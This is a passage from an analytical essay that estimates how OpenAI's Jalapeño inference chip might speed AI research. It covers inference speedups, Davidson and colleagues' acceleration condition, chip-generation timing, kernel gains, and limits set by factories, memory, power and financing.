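Some of the saving from developing a chip in-house comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one, not from better design. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control of hardware* reports that Amazon claims savings of 30–40% on certain workloads from its own chips, but doesn't separate the two sources. Switching to a lower margin reduces costs once rather than with each chip generation, so it adds nothing to a self-reinforcing loop.

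### How an inference chip could help research

Jalapeño is an inference chip, meant for running finished models, though TechSpot earlier cited industry sources as saying it could also train them. Even if it only runs models, it could speed up research by freeing other processors for training and experiments.

Suppose Jalapeño handles a tenth of a company's computing and research uses a quarter. The extra matrix circuits save 4% of the time on that tenth, which frees 0.4% of the company's computing. If all of that goes to research, research compute rises by 1.6%. In the production function with equal inputs and $r = -1$, the pace of research then rises by about 0.8%.

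If the company instead replaces Blackwell systems with chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt, it needs a third less power for that tenth of its computing. The power saved could run 13% more research compute, which would speed up research by about 6%. The company would have to buy the extra research processors, and AI-designed circuits would account for only part of the gain. The gain would also be smaller if the company would otherwise have used Rubin systems.

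Jalapeño could contribute more directly to reinforcement learning by running the model's many attempts at a task while other processors update the weights. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's team is interested in how to make good use of a million attempts at once.

Faster answers would help too, because an AI agent doing research has to complete many steps in sequence. On Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, Jalapeño finished requests in 1.56 seconds, compared with 5.31 seconds for the Nvidia system. If an agent spends 60% of a project generating text and 40% waiting for experiments, this speedup would make the project about 1.7 times as fast. If it spends 10% generating text and 90% waiting for experiments such as training runs, the project would be only about 1.08 times as fast.

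The longest route is financial. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models and products, which bring in revenue to pay for the next generation of infrastructure. The effect could be large, but it depends on customers and competitors as well as on chips.

### When the loop speeds up

A loop can keep making chips better without speeding up. Davidson and colleagues give a condition for acceleration: doubling the inputs to research must more than double its output. Let $q$ be the number of times output doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, and research effort grows in step with output, each doubling takes

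$$2^{1/q - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. At $q = 1$, every doubling takes equally long. At $q = 1.2$, which is Davidson and colleagues' central estimate for software, each takes about 11% less time than the last. Their range for software runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last.

The historical figure for hardware is much higher. Each doubling of research inputs has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which would mean each doubling of computing power per dollar takes 43% less time than the last. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' time. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure if thinking increases without more laboratories or equipment, and a further drop as chips approach physical limits, though they still think it would probably exceed 1.

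The formula leaves out delays. To include them, suppose each chip generation takes 11 months that AI can't shorten and nine months of design work that it can. If the last generation made design research $g$ times as fast, and the next design is $d$ times as hard, the next generation takes

$$T = 11 + 9\,\frac{d}{g}$$

months. The cycle gets shorter only if $g$ is greater than $d$. In the optimistic example above, better chips made AI research 6% faster. If chip design speeds up by the same 6% while the next chip is 10% harder to design, the cycle lengthens slightly, from 20 months to 20.3.

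Progress can still accelerate if each generation brings a larger improvement. If every generation is $G$ times as good as the last, performance doubles every

$$\frac{T\ln 2}{\ln G}$$

months. A 1.5-fold improvement every 20 months doubles performance in about 34 months. With instant RTL work and an 11-month cycle, it would take 19 months. To go faster than that, a company would have to enlarge the gain per generation or shorten the fixed stages. Davidson and colleagues expect better AI to shorten them, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories.

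A quicker second generation of Jalapeño would not prove that the loop is accelerating, because the models that help design it have improved mostly on other companies' processors and through better training methods. The loop's contribution is the part of the speedup that OpenAI wouldn't have had without Jalapeño.

### Improving chips that are already installed

Better kernels and compilers can take effect within days. In less than two weeks, Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some response speeds. The team also went from spreading a model across eight chips to 32 in eight days.

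OpenAI's simulator of the chip, chilisim, predicts performance to within 5% of measurements on the real hardware. The team can use it to check performance before running anything on the chip. This is a good environment by the standards of the experience argument, because the simulator is accurate and the team can correct it using measurements from the physical chip.

A faster kernel can add more computing than a faster chip at first, even if its gain is smaller, because it can be deployed sooner. Suppose a new kernel makes a company's whole fleet 10% faster today, while a new chip that is 50% faster arrives in 20 months and replaces half the fleet over the following year. During those 32 months, the kernel adds as much computing as the original fleet does in 3.2 months, while the chip adds about 1.5 months' worth. After that, the chip adds more each month, because it keeps the fleet 25% faster.

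Kernels also have much less room to improve. If a program uses 40% of a chip's maximum speed, the best possible kernel can make it 2.5 times as fast, and each improvement leaves less room for the next. Jalapeño's rapid early gains came when its software was only months old, so they are weak evidence of the pace a year later. New chips raise the maximum and give kernel writers more to do. Better algorithms can bring larger gains than better kernels because they reduce the amount of calculation needed. Davidson and colleagues' trillion-fold estimate for software comes mainly from learning more efficiently, not from faster kernels.

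### Factories, memory, power and money

A good chip design still has to compete for manufacturing capacity. Jalapeño and Rubin use the same TSMC process, and both need HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. If TSMC can't make more wafers, each Jalapeño takes the place of another chip, and the gain is only how much better Jalapeño is than that chip.

That difference depends on what is scarce. OpenAI is short of electrical power rather than money or floor space, according to Shan and colleagues, so it benefits from Jalapeño's high performance per watt. Jalapeño would compare less well if factory capacity were the limit. Its computing die peaks at 13.4 quadrillion operations a second in a 4-bit number format, while a Rubin die of similar size peaks at 17.5 quadrillion in a similar format. Rubin may therefore offer more arithmetic per wafer, although programs rarely reach the peak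 on either chip. If memory were the limit, a smaller multiplier would not help.

OpenAI (2025) announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029, and Moomoo's *Broadcom Q2 2026 earnings conference call* records a contract for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. A Jalapeño system with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would power roughly a million chips. Each chip has six memory modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, so that year's deployment would need about six million modules.

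Power is hard to add quickly because connecting to the grid takes longer than installing processors. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. A more efficient chip also helps, because it does more computing with the same power. Shan and colleagues say that B0, the revised version of Jalapeño, will do about 25% more work per watt than the first version. B0 was still in the factory when they wrote, so this was probably a forecast. If it is right, using B0 throughout the 1.3-gigawatt deployment would add as much computing as another 325 megawatts or so of the original chips.

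Even if power is the limit today, money could become the limit later. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a first financing round of $35 billion for Anthropic's one-gigawatt deployment of Broadcom chips. At that price, 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $45 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as a tape-out. Even if AI made chip design free, the total cost would hardly change. But AI could still make the spending more productive, since a design that does 10% more work for the same money is worth billions of dollars at this scale.

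Once existing factories are running at capacity, further growth depends on the chip production loop. Davidson and colleagues consider it the most likely of the three loops to accelerate eventually, because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories. In their gradual scenario, better software and chips aren't enough to accelerate progress, so AI at first improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as automated industry expands.
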